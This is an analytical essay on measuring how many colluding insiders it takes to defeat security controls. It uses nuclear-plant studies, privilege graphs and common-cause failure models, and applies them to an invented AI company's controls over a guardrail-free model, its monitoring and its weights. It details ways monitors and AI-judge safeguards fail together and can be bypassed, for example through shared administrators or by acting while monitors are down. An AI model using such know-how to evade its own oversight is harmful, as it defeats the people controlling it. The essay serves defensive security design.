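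The 0.55 is probably too high for the model as it stands. Many plans depend on the same equipment, and plans that involved tampering with one particular valve accounted for about three-quarters of the estimated risk. If that valve held, most of the plans would fail together, but the formula treats each plan as an independent chance of success. It also lets the thieves go on to the next plan after a failed attempt as if nobody had caught them or repaired anything.

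Some of the inputs were guesses. For random faults, the team used published failure rates but often had to assume how frequently staff would inspect the equipment. For tampering, it asked whether an insider could bring the necessary tools, reach the device, disable it and avoid a timely response. The team set the probability to 1 wherever the answer seemed yes, and chose the other figures by engineering judgement. It gave one device a probability of 0.1 and another a probability of 1.

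Lambert and colleagues put more weight on comparisons than on the absolute figures. They ranked devices by importance by dividing one probability by another, and argued that consistent errors would therefore tend to cancel. That is reasonable if the team was equally pessimistic about every device, but it doesn't help if they misjudged one, because thieves could choose the device that is easier to disable than the team thought.

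The study's most useful results depend less on these guesses. The team found that nobody monitored an important control cabinet during maintenance, that the main computer system was unavailable too often, and that some alarms and valves had no inspection schedule. A designer could fix all three without accepting the 0.15 figure. The team also repeated the substitution with power and utility supplies in place of people, and found that supply failures would give a thief little help because every failure raised an alarm.

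The amount stolen affected what the thieves had to do. When they used tampering, stealing 5 kilograms required someone to falsify a laboratory measurement, but stealing half a gram did not. An AI company should likewise decide how much unrestricted use counts as success for an insider. A few prompts might go unnoticed, while a month of heavy use might require help from whoever checks the computing bills.

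Lambert and colleagues acknowledged the method's main weakness. Every event in their graph reached the final sets, so the calculation was complete in a narrow sense, but they could not claim that the method was "complete with respect to the real world". If the analyst overlooks an exit or a way to disable a monitor, the analysis misses the thefts that depend on it. This error can only make the collusion number too high, and so overstate the store's security, because a newly discovered route may need fewer people than the known ones but cannot raise the minimum. The Livermore result of three is therefore an upper limit for that store.

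### Trying every group of insiders

Livermore soon built a simpler tool. In *Safeguard Vulnerability Analysis Program (SVAP) Executive Summary*, completed in December 1979, Gilman, Dittmore and colleagues complained that the fault-tree method "mimicked the complexity of the system it analyzed" and needed a highly trained analyst. Their replacement began with a handbook of forms. For each monitor, an inspector recorded who had authorised access to it, how likely it was to fail, who responded to its alarm and which documents let material pass without setting it off.

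Gilman and colleagues used a computer program to work out the combinations. They expected data entry for a typical plant to take about a day, after which one run could assess up to ten targets. The program covered only insiders who avoided violence, so its results don't apply to a thief who threatens a guard.

One of its outputs was a plot of the thieves' chance of success against the number of colluders. A company would learn more from this plot than from the collusion number alone, because two people might be able to complete a route but have little chance of success, while a third might make success likely. An AI company could also use the forms to list who can satisfy each control, who can change it and who receives its alerts.

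*Matrix Analysis of the Insider Threat* (McDaniel, Glancy and Huszar, 1979) described a rival method from the company Science Applications, a program called MAIT. The program stored a plant's layout, safeguards, staff groups and operating conditions as matrices, or tables of numbers. It also stored the threats to be considered and generated every possible path for each one. MAIT starts from an assumed threat and finds what the people involved could do, whereas the Livermore fault tree starts from a theft and works back to the people it needs.

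This means the analyst chooses the number of colluders in advance. Goldman, James and colleagues explained in *Insider Threat Vulnerability Analysis* (1985) that MAIT's users had usually assumed one insider or two working together, although the program could handle many more. A search that stops at two can show that an attack on a plant would take at least three colluders, but not whether it would take three or ten.

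Stopping early is practical because the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. A company with 200 employees has 19,900 possible pairs and 1,313,400 possible groups of three. Treating employees with the same permissions as one class makes the search much smaller, but the analyst then has to account for collusion between two people in the same class. The 1985 update says that an evaluation this broad is beyond an analyst without a computer. MAIT could check every combination in its data, but people still had to collect the details of every safeguard by hand, so it could not find a permission that nobody had recorded.

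The US regulator also wanted to know whether MAIT could analyse sabotage at commercial reactors. *MAIT Application to the Analysis of Commercial Power Plants* (Goldman, Chapman and colleagues, 1981) considered the threat from a single insider. Some acts of sabotage require access to two or more areas, so the program looked for employees authorised to enter more than one of the areas needed for the same act. The same overlap makes a set smaller when an analyst merges duplicates.

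Goldman, Chapman and colleagues also compared ways to reduce the risk, including rules that required several people to be present, and simulated how much staff, equipment and disruption each would involve. An AI company would have to make the same comparison. Taking the deputy's job away from the model owner costs almost nothing and raises the contractor's collusion number from two to three. A permanent second approver for every request might do the same at much greater expense.

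### The fewest conspirators in a privilege graph

People can pass permissions to one another, so a privilege graph can also be used to count the people needed to transfer a permission. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, found the exact number of people needed to move a right to someone who lacks it, in a system where people can only take, grant, create and remove rights. Snyder counts anyone who has to perform one of these operations as a conspirator.

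The method builds a second graph, called a conspiracy graph, in which the points are people:

1. For each person, list everyone and everything they can take rights from or grant rights to, including at the end of a chain of "take" rights. Add the person to their own list.
2. Connect two people if their lists overlap at a point where a right can change hands. One must be able to put the right there and the other to take it out, or the point must be one of the two people.
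3. Find the shortest path between the person who wants the right and the person who has it, and count the people on it, including both ends.

Snyder proved that this is the minimum number of conspirators needed. If the right must end up with a file or program instead of a person, the path starts from someone who can grant rights to that file or program. The other end of the path is adjusted the same way if a file or program holds the right initially.

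An example with eight people appears in UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026). With names in place of its letters, suppose Xin wants the right to use a guardrail-free model and only Erin has it. The relevant permissions are:

- Erin can grant rights to Dana.
- Chris can take rights from Dana and grant rights to Blair.
- Blair can grant rights to a service account.
- Xin can take rights from that service account.

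In the conspiracy graph, Xin is connected to Blair, Blair to Chris, and Chris to Erin. Dana is connected to both Chris and Erin. The other three people are connected only among themselves, so they cannot help. The shortest path is Xin–Blair–Chris–Erin, which means that four conspirators are necessary. They need five steps:

1. Erin grants the right to Dana.
2. Chris takes it from Dana.
3. Chris grants it to Blair.
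4. Blair grants it to the service account.
5. Xin takes it from the service account.

Dana briefly holds the right but applies no rule, so Dana is not a conspirator. The count does not account for the possibility that, in a real company, Dana would notice the unexpected permission and report it.

The direction of each permission matters. If Erin and Chris could both take rights from Dana but neither could grant any, Erin could not leave the right with Dana. Dana would have to act, Erin and Chris would no longer be directly connected, and the shortest path would have five people. Similarly, Erin and one of the three outsiders can both reach another account in the example, but they are not connected because no right can pass between them through it.

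Snyder distinguishes sharing a right from stealing it. In a theft, nobody who originally holds the right may grant it, so Erin's first step would count as sharing. An original holder may still grant other rights during a theft, because a thief could trick them into it. The count of conspirators can therefore include people who do not know they are helping with a theft.

The calculation is easy even for a large organisation, partly because each take-grant rule needs only one person to act. With 1,000 people, there are 499,500 pairs to check before the search for the shortest path. The model cannot represent a permission that two people must approve together, which is the kind of control companies use to raise a collusion number. If an analyst drew the graph as though either approver were enough, the collusion number would be too low.

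Snyder left open the problem of finding out afterwards who took part, which is hard because conspirators can remove the rights they used. Bishop (1996) worked on a related problem in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, which extends the analysis to information, finds how many people are necessary and sufficient to share it, and uses the results to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network.

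The extension matters when a colleague forwards prompts and returns the answers, because this transfers no permission. Transferring the right still takes four people by Snyder's calculation, but Erin and Xin can transfer the answers without anyone else.

### Checking that no small group has every permission

A company might prefer to choose the minimum number of people first and then check its permissions against it. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines such a policy, which requires at least *k* people to complete a task. If the task needs the permissions *p*₁ to *pₙ*, no *k* − 1 people may together hold all of them.

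Their example is a company that buys goods. Placing the order, confirming that the goods have arrived, recording the invoice and authorising payment each require a separate permission. The policy requires at least three people to complete a purchase. Alice works in both the warehouse and finance, so she can confirm the arrival and authorise payment. Bob belongs to accounting and quality control, so he can record the invoice and place the order. Together they hold all four permissions, so the policy fails.

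Checking individuals is enough when *k* is two. For larger values, the analyst has to consider groups, and the problem becomes hard. Li and colleagues show this with the set covering problem, which is to decide whether a limited number of sets from a collection together include every item on a list. If each item is a permission and each set is one person's permissions, a small group that breaks the policy is a small collection of sets that covers the list.

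If somebody names such a group, anyone can check it quickly by adding up the members' permissions. Proving that no such group exists is harder, because checking the policy is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

In practice, the difficulty depends mostly on *k*. For a company with 200 relevant employees, a computer can easily check all 1,313,400 groups of three to show that no three people can complete a task together. Trying every group of nine would mean checking more than a million billion groups. An AI company that wants a collusion number of three or four can therefore get an exact answer.

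The policy covers a single task that requires every permission. Because there are alternative routes to unrestricted model use, the company has to check each minimal attack set separately. Requiring three people for the route through the model owner achieves little if two people can get the same access through a configuration change.

Many companies enforce separation of duties with simpler rules that forbid anyone from holding certain roles at once. Checking that people follow these rules is easy, because the program only has to count each person's roles. Li and colleagues found that verifying that the rules enforce the policy is much harder. This problem is also coNP-complete, even when every rule concerns just two roles and the policy only requires that no individual can complete the task alone.

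In the purchasing example, a rule that nobody may hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles is enough to require three people, since each role has a permission that the others lack. If an administrator later gave the finance role the other two permissions, everyone would still obey the rule, but one person in finance would hold all three permissions. No rule about combinations of roles can help when a single role has every permission. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the policy separate from the rules meant to enforce it, so that someone can check one against the other when permissions change. They also show how to translate the check into a standard logic problem for which good software exists.

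The difficulty remains in newer systems. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan and Ray, 2025) proved that the safety problem in a more recent access-control model is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. The paper's algorithm did far better than trying every possibility, but realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes slowed it almost to its worst case. Mutual-exclusion rules, which companies add to separate duties, can therefore slow the analysis.

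All these checks look at permissions at one moment, but a person's permissions can change between the steps of a route. Li and colleagues describe Bob placing an order, losing the permission to place orders, and then gaining the permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can still pay for his own order. At an AI company, someone might approve a colleague's access to a guardrail-free model, move to the monitoring team, and then exempt the same colleague from logging. A daily check would show that the permissions to approve and exempt always belonged to different people. To prevent this, the company could cancel a person's outstanding approvals when they change jobs, or record who performed each step and block that person from performing the next.

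## When two controls count as one

The collusion number falls when one person can satisfy two controls. Two controls can also fail together even when different people run them, if both rely on the same login system or data. Controls are independent only if no single person, system or event can defeat both.

### A test for each pair

For every pair of controls, the analyst asks whether they share any of the following:

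| Shared element | How both controls could fail |
|---|---|
| Administrator | One person maintains both tools and can switch off either |
| Login system | Both controls accept the same false identity |
| Data source | Two monitors read one log, so neither detects an action missing from it |
| Software component | One faulty update or setting stops both |
| Supplier | An outage or a dishonest employee at one vendor affects both |
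| Budget holder | One executive can cut the staff who operate both |
| Manager | Both approvers report to someone who can press them to agree |

A company with 40 controls has 780 pairs, so asking seven questions about each pair would mean 5,460 questions. It is quicker to make a spreadsheet of 280 entries, with a row for each control and seven columns for its administrator, login system and so on, and sort each column to find the repeats.

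A shared element doesn't always reduce the count. To find out, the analyst adds it to the attack tree as another step. The invented company's contractor needed both the model owner's approval, *b*, and an exemption from monitoring, *c*. Suppose one tool records both decisions, and let *s* stand for changing its records. The contractor's tree becomes:

(*b* + *s*)(*c* + *s*) = *s* + *bc*

If *s* requires only the consent of the tool's administrator, the contractor's count falls from two to one. If it requires the consent of three people, the controls still aren't independent, but the count stays at two because getting the approval and the exemption is easier than getting all three to consent.

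### What chemical engineers accept as a layer

Chemical engineers have strict rules about which safeguards they may count. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something will start to go wrong, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. If a tank starts to overfill once in ten years and each of two safeguards fails once in 100 demands, the predicted spill frequency is once in 100,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

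Petro Solutions' *Rules for independent protection layer IPL* gives three requirements. A safeguard must be able to prevent the accident, it must be independent of the initiating event and of the components of any other layer already counted, and somebody must be able to verify its performance. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists seven attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change.

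For an AI company, the initiating event is an insider's attempt to gain unrestricted model use. A control that the insider operates is therefore not a layer against that insider, though it may be one against everyone else. If the insider is the head of monitoring, the company can count the model owner's approval as a layer but not the monitor. The company can easily audit a monitor by sending a harmless test request and checking that the alert reaches someone who responds.

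*Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, quotes a standard on a less obvious kind of sharing. Under that standard, a safety system should not use a device from the ordinary control system if the device's failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. An AI company would break this rule if its monitor took the list of authorised users from the same tool that grants access, because anyone who added themselves to the list would gain access and the monitor would classify them as authorised.

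Even engineers who know these rules get them wrong. UKOPA (2008), the British pipeline operators' association, reports that after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, operators of similar sites were to fit overfill protection that was physically and electrically separate from the tank's level gauges. When the authorities reviewed a sample of the sites' safety assessments, they found fundamental errors.

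### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several controls. The beta-factor model represents it with one number, β, the share of each control's failures that come from causes that also defeat the other. If each control fails with probability *q*, then:

P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Suppose two controls each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together once in 10,000 demands. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 demands, which is roughly eleven times as often. The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance.

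| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controls fail together about once in | Three controls fail together about once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 5,050 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 925 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 199 | 200 |

The third column assumes that the common cause defeats all three controls. With a 10% share, adding a third control reduces the risk by almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise notes that a fairly small common cause can dominate when the separate failures are rare.

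β is hard to estimate. In 1,000 tests, the pair with a 10% share would fail together about once on average, and about a third of such series would contain no joint failure. A series without one would therefore be weak evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

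### The Knight and Leveson experiment

β may not be close to zero even when separate teams build separate things. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several such versions and taking the majority answer to make software more reliable.

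Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million simulated inputs and recorded a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

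The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The shared failures involved versions from both universities, so they could not have come from the programmers having the same teacher. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same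 places.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment had used a casual classroom process with inadequate testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study, which had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, a better rate than any the UCLA group had published. They also said that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes made both fail on the same input. A NASA-led group then tested 20 programs from a project involving four universities and also found that failures were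 not independent. The reply gives one side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss because John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group.

Knight and Leveson insisted that their conclusion was narrow. The program versions did not fail independently on this problem, so calculations that assume independence may overstate reliability. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that several versions are no better than one.

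The experiment also reveals a gap in the pairwise test. Two controls can share none of the seven elements and still fail on the same request because their designers overlooked the same case. For example, the approval rules and the monitor might both cover employees but omit AI agents with their own accounts. The analyst should therefore ask each control's owner which cases the control would miss, and compare the answers.

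### Whether layered AI safeguards fail together

AI systems now write software and check each other's work, so the same question applies to them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI programmers. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using different AI systems or programming languages did not eliminate the shared failures, and many programs made the same geometrical mistake about circles.

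Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that benefit came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the original average.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One was a set of fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

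| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In Yang's study, two judges both missed nearly five times as many actions as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different vendors made little difference, so using different vendors is weak evidence of independence. The rules and the judge came close to the prediction for independent controls, but only seven actions got past both, too few to establish that they were independent. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in an area they had not been designed for.

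Improving one safeguard did not necessarily improve the combination. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the panels of three judges already stopped every additional action it caught. Several results also depended on whether referring an action to a human counted as catching it. An AI company has to decide the same thing about alerts from its monitors, since an alert doesn't stop an action unless someone responds to it.

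Upgrading the models may make the overlap worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as capability rises, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that upgrades two AI reviewers should therefore test them together again.

The methods used to make models safe may have the same problem. In a theoretical paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven of these methods with seven ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses. They calculated that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

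### Why insiders make dependence worse

Chance models average over good and bad moments, but an insider can choose a bad one. Suppose two reviewers decide separately. On ordinary days, neither approves any harmful changes. On release days, which are one day in ten, each approves half of them because everyone is in a hurry. Each reviewer's average failure rate is therefore 5%.

| Assumption | Chance that both approve a harmful change |
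|---|---|
| The reviewers fail independently at their average rate | 1 in 400 |
| The change arrives on a random day | 1 in 40 |
| The insider submits it on a release day | 1 in 4 |

The reviewers never talk to each other in this example, and neither can influence the other. They fail at the same time because the same deadline affects both.

An insider can defeat even controls that fail independently by choosing when to act. If two monitors are each down 1% of the time at random, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. An action at a random time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in those minutes, but an insider who can see both monitors' status can wait for them. Insiders can also cause the failure they need, which is why the estimated chance of theft in the Livermore study rose so sharply once the thieves could tamper with equipment.

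Probability is still useful because, as Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defenders remain uncertain about what an attacker knows and when an attack will come, even when it is deliberate. But the company needs the probability of failure at the moment an insider would choose to attack. If the controls share a known element, the company should ask who can reach it and what stands in their way.

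Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between separating controls and deliberately making them different. Separation removes shared causes of failure, and can realistically achieve independence at best. Deliberate differences can in theory do better, because each control can be strongest where the other is weakest. In the example, the chance that both reviewers would approve a harmful change would fall to zero if the second reviewer came from a team with no release deadline and was as careful on release days as on any other.

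### People who say yes together

A shared technical cause can defeat two controls without anyone making a bad decision. The model owner and the head of monitoring may both be scrupulous, but if the login system accepts a false identity, both will approve a request from the wrong person. The remedy is technical, such as a second identity check that the login system's administrator cannot change.

Two approvers may tend to agree because they have the same manager, want the same project to succeed, or rely on the same explanation of why someone needs access. Giving them separate accounts and tools would not help. It would be better to choose approvers with different managers, let each examine the evidence directly, and let them refuse without the requester knowing who objected.

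A technical cause belongs in the attack tree as a step that defeats both controls. Approvers still have a choice, and either might report the request, so the analyst should count them as two controls but also give the count that would apply if the second approver always followed the first. If the insider manages both approvers and can order them to approve, there may be only one knowing participant.

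Adding people can also make each of them less careful. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that more nuclear security forces could produce less security, partly because of social shirking. Suppose one approver working alone misses 10% of harmful requests. If two approvers rely on each other and each misses 40%, together they miss 16%, even if their mistakes are independent.

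### Reporting partly dependent controls

Controls that fail the independence test can still be worth having. Yang's two AI judges overlapped heavily, but together they missed half as many harmful actions as either did alone. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about separately written programs. Their failures were correlated, but the programs were still much more reliable on average when combined.

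A partly dependent control can also delay an insider, leave evidence and deter an attempt. A second request takes time and gives another person a chance to ask questions. An insider who doesn't know about the shared element has to plan for both controls. These benefits are smallest against the people who run the shared system, since they know about it and may be able to alter its records. A log is much better evidence if the company keeps a copy where those people cannot change it.

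Yang suggests expressing the protection as a number of equivalent layers, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the joint failure rate by the logarithm of the controls' typical failure rate (their geometric mean). By this measure, the two AI judges provide about 1.3 layers, and the pair of controls that fail together once in 925 demands would provide 1.5. This is a good way to summarise tests of automated safeguards, but it describes average conditions and would overstate the protection if an insider can predict when the controls are weak.

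For insiders, it is clearer to report the controls and their shared element together. The contractor's entry might read:

| Item | Entry for the contractor |
|---|---|
| Controls on the route | 2: the model owner's approval and the monitoring exemption |
| Shared element | The tool that records both decisions |
| Who can change it | One administrator |
| Fewest controls, including the shortcut | 1 |
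| What the second control still adds | A day's delay, and a copy of the request that the administrator cannot alter |

The entry records what the second control does but counts the pair as one layer. If the company moved exemptions to another tool with a different administrator, and the two tools shared nothing else, the contractor's count would return to two.

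## A worked example with four roles and seven controls

To decide which controls to strengthen, a company has to work out the numbers for several roles together rather than for one contractor, because a control that stops one role may do nothing against another. It also has to recalculate the numbers whenever permissions change.

Suppose a second invented company, larger than the one in the earlier examples, has seven controls on four routes. Anyone in any role can attempt every route.

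| Route | Controls |
|---|---|
| Use the guardrail-free model | *A*, access approval, and *M*, usage monitoring |
| Retrain an ordinary model | *T*, review of training jobs, and *M*, usage monitoring |
| Change a model's settings | *C*, code review, and *R*, release approval |
| Copy the weights | *W*, approval to open the weight store, and *X*, a limit on outgoing transfers |

Monitoring (*M*) is on two routes because the same system monitors use of both the guardrail-free model and any retrained one. The example assumes that a settings change can lift every restriction, including monitoring, so *M* is missing from that route. It is also missing from the last route, because copied weights run on someone else's computers.

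The identity administrators, who manage accounts and permissions, run *A*, *T* and *W*. The monitoring analysts run *M*. Three other people each run one of *C*, *R* and *X*. Whoever runs a control can satisfy it or switch it off without anyone else's agreement, even for their own request. The other two roles, a research engineer and the chief executive, run no controls.

### Counts for the whole company

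In attack tree notation, the routes are *AM* + *TM* + *CR* + *WX*. Each term is a minimal attack set with two controls, so the weakest route has two.

To find the blocking sets, the analyst swaps AND and OR:

(*A* + *M*)(*T* + *M*)(*C* + *R*)(*W* + *X*) = (*M* + *AT*)(*C* + *R*)(*W* + *X*)

Multiplying this out gives eight blocking sets. The four smallest have three controls each: *M*, one of *C* or *R*, and one of *W* or *X*. The other four replace *M* with both *A* and *T*, so they have four controls each. A company that could make only three controls reliable would therefore start with monitoring.

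The company's seven controls also form two separate layers, each of which would stop every route even if the other failed completely. One layer consists of *M*, *C* and *W*, and the other of *A*, *T*, *R* and *X*. A third layer is impossible because each route has only two controls.

There are four ways to divide the controls into two layers. Each route must have one control in each layer, so *A* and *T* have to go in the layer without *M*. The company must also separate *C* from *R* and *W* from *X*, but it can choose which control in each pair goes in which layer.

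The reason to prefer one of these divisions comes from who runs each control, not from the diagram. If *W* is in the same layer as *M*, the administrators run controls in both layers. If the company counts *M*, *R* and *X* as one layer and *A*, *T*, *C* and *W* as the other, nobody runs a control in both. With that division, monitoring, release approval and the transfer limit would still cover all four routes even if every administrator took part in a plot.

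### Subtracting what each role runs

For each role, the analyst removes the controls that the role runs and counts the rest:

| Route | Research engineer | Chief executive | Monitoring analyst | Identity administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail-free model | *A*, *M* | *A*, *M* | *A* | *M* |
| Retraining | *T*, *M* | *T*, *M* | *T* | *M* |
| Settings change | *C*, *R* | *C*, *R* | *C*, *R* | *C*, *R* |
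| Copying weights | *W*, *X* | *W*, *X* | *W*, *X* | *X* |
| **Fewest controls left** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The engineer and the chief executive have identical columns because neither runs a control. This describes most chief executives poorly, and a later step changes it.

The analyst and the administrator both have a count of one, but raising it would take different changes for each. The analyst has two routes with one control each. Adding a control on access to the guardrail-free model would not raise the count, because the retraining route would still have only one. The administrator has three routes with one control each, so the company would have to add a control to each route or find one that covers all three.

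Replacing each control with the person who runs it gives the collusion number. Using the guardrail-free model requires an administrator and an analyst, as does retraining. A settings change requires the code reviewer and the release approver. Copying the weights requires an administrator and the owner of the transfer limit. The instigator adds one person to each group unless they already belong to it.

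| Instigator | Controls left | Collusion number | Possible accomplices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | 2 | 3 | Any of the three pairs |
| Chief executive | 2 | 3 | Any of the three pairs |
| Monitoring analyst | 1 | 2 | An administrator |
| Identity administrator | 1 | 2 | An analyst or the owner of the transfer limit |

If the company has four administrators and six analysts, each administrator has seven possible accomplices, while each analyst has four. The collusion number is two for both roles.

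No arrangement of controls can make these numbers unlimited because, as Bishop and colleagues note, a large enough group of colluders can defeat any process. They aimed to make attacks require more people, so that attacks would not be worthwhile.

### One extra permission

Now suppose the administrators manage the membership of every group in the company, including the group that controls monitoring. Any administrator can then join that group and switch monitoring off.

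The administrator's count falls from one to zero. An administrator can approve their own access to the guardrail-free model, take control of monitoring and use the model without restrictions. The collusion number falls to one, because nobody else has to take part.

The engineer and the chief executive now need one accomplice instead of two, since an administrator can defeat both *A* and *M*. A simple count of controls would not show this change, because both controls are still there and the engineer runs neither. The independence test now counts *A* and *M* as one control, because a single person can defeat both. The analyst's numbers stay the same, since an analyst already needed only an administrator.

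The two layers also stop being independent, although an inventory would still list seven controls, all working as designed. *M* has to be in a different layer from *A* and *T*, so the administrators can now defeat some controls in both layers, however the company divides them.

This weakness is well known. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, says that the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which reproduces one of the catalogue's entries, explains that people with privileged access to a system that also audits them may be able to stop the auditing or alter its records.

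The permission is easy to overlook because it depends on two systems. The monitoring tool's settings show which group controls the tool, and the identity system shows that administrators can edit groups. In a privilege graph, these two facts form a path from administrator to monitoring with no control on it. NIST warns that violations of separation of duties can span several systems, and advises organisations to consider all their systems when they write the policy.

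### An order from the chief executive

So far the chief executive has had the same numbers as a research engineer. Suppose instead that the chief executive can obtain any approval by ordering it. *A*, *T*, *C*, *R* and *W* all depend on approval, so the chief executive can get past all five. Monitoring and the transfer limit don't depend on approval, so they remain.

| Route | Controls left for an executive whose orders obtain any approval |
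|---|---|
| Guardrail-free model | *M* |
| Retraining | *M* |
| Settings change | None |
| Copying weights | *X* |

The executive's count is zero because the settings change relies only on two approvals. It would be zero even if the administrators had no power over monitoring.

A settings change still involves three people, because the code reviewer and the release approver both have to act. If those two obey without knowing the purpose, and the company counts only knowing participants, the collusion number is one.

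Until the company has evidence of how much authority its executives really have over approvals, it should report both counts, which are two if staff can refuse an order and zero if they can't. A large gap between the counts means that the company's protection against its chief executive depends on its staff being willing to refuse.

### Two repairs

The company first considers moving monitoring out of the administrators' reach. Somebody outside the identity team has to manage the monitoring group's membership, because administrators who were only removed from the group could add themselves again. NIST notes that a person removed from a group may keep their access to an object until they next try to open it, so the company should end any open sessions before it counts the repair as complete.

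Moving monitoring restores the administrator's count to one and everybody's collusion number to what it was before the extra permission.

The other repair is to require an independent second person to approve every administrator action. NIST calls this dual authorization, or two-person control. It adds one approval, *S*, to the use of *A*, *T* and *W*, so it covers all three routes on which the administrator had only one control left.

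Bishop and colleagues point out that repeating an analysis on a modified process can show whether the modification works. The following table gives the results for each repair alone and then for both together. Each cell lists the number of controls, then the collusion number. The last column counts only people who knowingly take part.

| State of the company | Engineer | Executive, if staff can refuse | Analyst | Administrator | Executive, if orders obtain any approval |
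|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra permission | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| With the extra permission | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Monitoring moved | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Second person required | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Both repairs | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |

With both repairs, the administrator's count rises to two. To use the guardrail-free model, an administrator would need the second person's approval and would have to get past the monitoring.

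The second-person rule alone leaves the administrator's count at one, because the administrator would have to persuade only one person, who could approve both the access to the model and the takeover of monitoring. The rule raises the analysts' count to two, because an administrator can no longer approve their request alone. Moving monitoring does not change their count, because they already run it.

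If the company can make only one of the changes immediately, the second-person rule is the better choice according to the table. But moving monitoring is less disruptive, because the company does it once, while a second approval delays every later administrator action. NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people where safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible company might move monitoring this week and introduce the second-person rule more slowly.

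The benefit disappears if the second person is a monitoring analyst, because the administrator then needs only that analyst's help to get approval and avoid monitoring, and the collusion number falls back to two. The same happens on the weights route if the second person owns the transfer limit. The second person must therefore run neither *M* nor *X*.

The administrators must also be unable to choose or replace the second person. This is awkward because organisations enforce separation of duties partly through account management, which is the administrators' job. If an administrator could appoint someone compliant, *S* would no longer protect against that administrator, whose count would return to one. To prevent this, the company could, for example, let its human resources department control the list of second approvers.

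NIST suggests that organisations rotate these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes a plot harder to arrange, because an administrator cannot be sure who will review a request next month, but it doesn't change any number in the table. It also means that more people hold the job over time. The company should keep the analysts and the transfer limit's owner out of the rotation.

With both repairs in place, all four roles have a count of two if staff can refuse the chief executive. The engineer's count is two because the settings change has two controls, while each of the other routes has three. A third control on settings changes would raise the engineer's count to three but leave the administrator's at two, because an administrator could still use the guardrail-free model by getting past *S* and *M*.

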